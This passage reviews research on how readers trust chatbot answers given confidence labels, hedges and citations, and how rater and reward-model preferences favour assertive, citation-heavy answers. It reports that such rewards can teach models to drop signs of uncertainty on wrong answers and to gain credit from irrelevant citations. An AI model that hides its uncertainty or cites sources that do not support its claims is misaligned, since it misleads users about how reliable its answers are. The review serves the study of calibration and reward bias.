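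In the survey, nearly 95% of people said they verified at least some chatbot answers, mostly by searching online or reviewing the chatbot's sources. They rarely asked the chatbot how confident it was. Most participants in the Theta experiment never clicked a link, so people may overestimate how much they check, but the survey also counted other kinds of checking, such as asking a friend.

In the experiment, each person saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer came with sources, a confidence indicator, both or neither. The researchers varied the stated confidence independently of whether the answer was right.

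People rated the accuracy of answers labeled high-confidence at 3.77 out of 5 and those labeled low-confidence at 3.62. The same participants rated right answers at 3.77 and wrong ones at 3.62, so the label affected their judgment about as much as whether the answer was right, and both effects were small. Trust also varied with the type of indicator, but many indicators did no better than having no indicator.

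Once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected trust. Indicators could still be useful, because readers need them before they know whether an answer is right. Trust fell by an average of 0.57 points after a high-confidence answer and 0.41 after a low-confidence one, and the researchers suggest that developers may do better with cautious indicators. However, high confidence had tended to raise trust at first, so part of the larger drop may reflect a higher starting point. The experiment could not measure whether participants would check sources, because they could not open them from a screenshot.

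### Expressing doubt in words

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested how readers respond to hedges expressed in words. They asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use the web. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong half the time. For two groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether the answer was right.

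| Group | Correct answers | Wish to use the system (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI answers with impersonal hedges | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| AI answers with first-person hedges | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| No AI answers | 74.2% | – |

First-person hedges improved people's accuracy but made them less willing to use the system. The smaller gain from impersonal hedges could be due to chance. People without AI answers were the most accurate, which makes sense because the system was often wrong.

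Random hedges probably helped by making people more cautious in general. When the system gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people in the first-person group answered correctly 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw hedges. This caution would be less useful with a more accurate system. Within the first-person group, a hedge raised accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% when the system was wrong and lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% when it was right. If people reacted the same way to a better system, random hedges would lower their overall accuracy once the system was right more than about 74% of the time. A good model's hedges therefore need to appear more often on its wrong answers than on its right ones.

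Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, studied hedges that match the model's confidence. They asked 301 people to estimate the chance that answers from three older models were right. When people read the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.6, compared with 0.75–0.78 for the models' internal confidence. The internal confidence therefore contained useful information about the models' reliability that the explanations left out.

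The researchers then varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded. People were more confident in the answer when the explanation sounded surer or was longer, but the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers analysed only the cases where the wording matched the model's confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

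However, people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Across these experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Participants could tell from the hedges which answers were doubtful, but they did not know the right ones. The people answering medical questions could search the web, which may explain why hedges improved their accuracy.

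A small change in wording can also have a large effect on whether people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% when it began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% when it began "I'm pretty confident it's". A developer who converts confidence scores into phrases should therefore test how readers understand each phrase.

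### How readers' preferences affect training

Readers' preferences can influence later models through reward models. If readers prefer answers that look well supported, a reward model may learn to reward the appearance of evidence.

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected about 12,000 votes from people who asked their own questions and compared answers from two models, nearly always ones that could search the web. They analysed the votes with the Bradley–Terry model, which developers also commonly use to train reward models. It gives answers A and B scores *r*A and *r*B, and the probability that a person prefers A is

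1 / (1 + exp(*r*B − *r*A)).

The researchers estimated how features of an answer affect its score. Answers with more citations tended to win. For about 800 conversations, a language model judged whether the cited pages supported the claims. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29, and irrelevant ones had a coefficient of 0.27. Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect. A reward model that learned these weights would reward an irrelevant citation almost as much as a supporting one.

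These are correlations, and answers with many irrelevant citations may have been better in other ways. But Ding's and Li's experiments, which assigned citations at random, also found that bad citations can raise trust. A reward that checks whether citations support the answer, like DR Tulu's, can counteract this preference. Developers can also ask raters whether a source supports the answer, as GopherCite's developers did.

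Raters' preferences about confidence cause a similar problem. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports that raters preferred assertive answers and that an assertive tone distorted their judgment of errors. It also gives early evidence that preference training makes models more assertive. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with added assurance 0.82 and hedged statements −1.86. The bias there was mainly against doubt rather than in favour of assurance, which also lowered the score. But *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models favoured answers that stated high numerical confidence.

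More recent work still finds a bias against hedging. *One Bias After Another* (2026) argues that a reward model should rank a plain right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer. OpenAI's Model Spec uses the same order. But every reward model in the study preferred plain wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. Their accuracy also fell by an average of 22.6% when the right answer contained a hedge. Training a language model with such a reward would teach it to leave out signs of uncertainty even when its answer is wrong.

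The researchers reduced this bias by adjusting the reward models. When an adjusted model could already identify the right answer, it scored plain answers higher than hedged ones; otherwise, it scored hedged answers higher. Developers may therefore be able to correct some of the bias without collecting new ratings.

### Would readers object to one marked date?

A developer might object that users dislike hedges, and participants were less willing to use the system that hedged in the first person. Yona and colleagues reply that a model can hedge one detail and state the rest plainly, as in "Valdorf studied in Uppsala and died in 1871, probably in March." In the medical experiment, half the answers had a hedge, and each hedge applied to the whole answer, so the results are weak evidence of how users would respond to a mark on a single date.

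No published experiment appears to have tested this reply directly, but some researchers have tested marking parts of an answer. Li and Aral highlighted text in colours that showed the model's confidence, which lowered participants' trust and willingness to share. They report that this happened whether the confidence was high or low, but participants saw either low-confidence highlights alone or both kinds together, so the experiment did not test high-confidence highlights alone. Lower trust may be appropriate when part of an answer is doubtful.

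*Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024) describes a test of highlights that showed how factual individual words and phrases were. Highlighting raised trust among people who started with low trust and lowered it among those who started with more. Some designs also made the answer easier to check. About 53% of participants preferred highlights on phrases and 27% preferred them on single words, so readers may find a mark on "in March 1871" more natural than one on "March" alone.

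Readers may also need help deciding what to do about a mark. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to look for doubtful passages in long answers, and very specific details often made them suspicious. Illingworth's view is that an exact percentage makes a sentence seem already checked. The difference may be because the *U-Lens* participants were looking for errors. The researchers then built a tool that ranks doubtful passages, explains the doubt and suggests what to do. In a test with 18 people, participants checked answers more efficiently with this tool than with confidence marks alone.

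Marking one detail could also affect how readers judge the rest of the answer. In the medical experiment, people who saw first-person hedges on some answers seemed more cautious about the others. A reader who sees "probably in March" might likewise start to doubt the year, or might instead assume that the model has verified every unmarked detail.

Researchers could test how readers respond to confidence marks by showing people the same biography with no marks, with one doubtful date marked, or with a general warning, and letting them look things up. They could record which version people prefer, what they believe about the marked and unmarked details, and which details they check. They could then train a reward model on those preferences and measure whether it gives a lower score to a biography that contains a single "probably".
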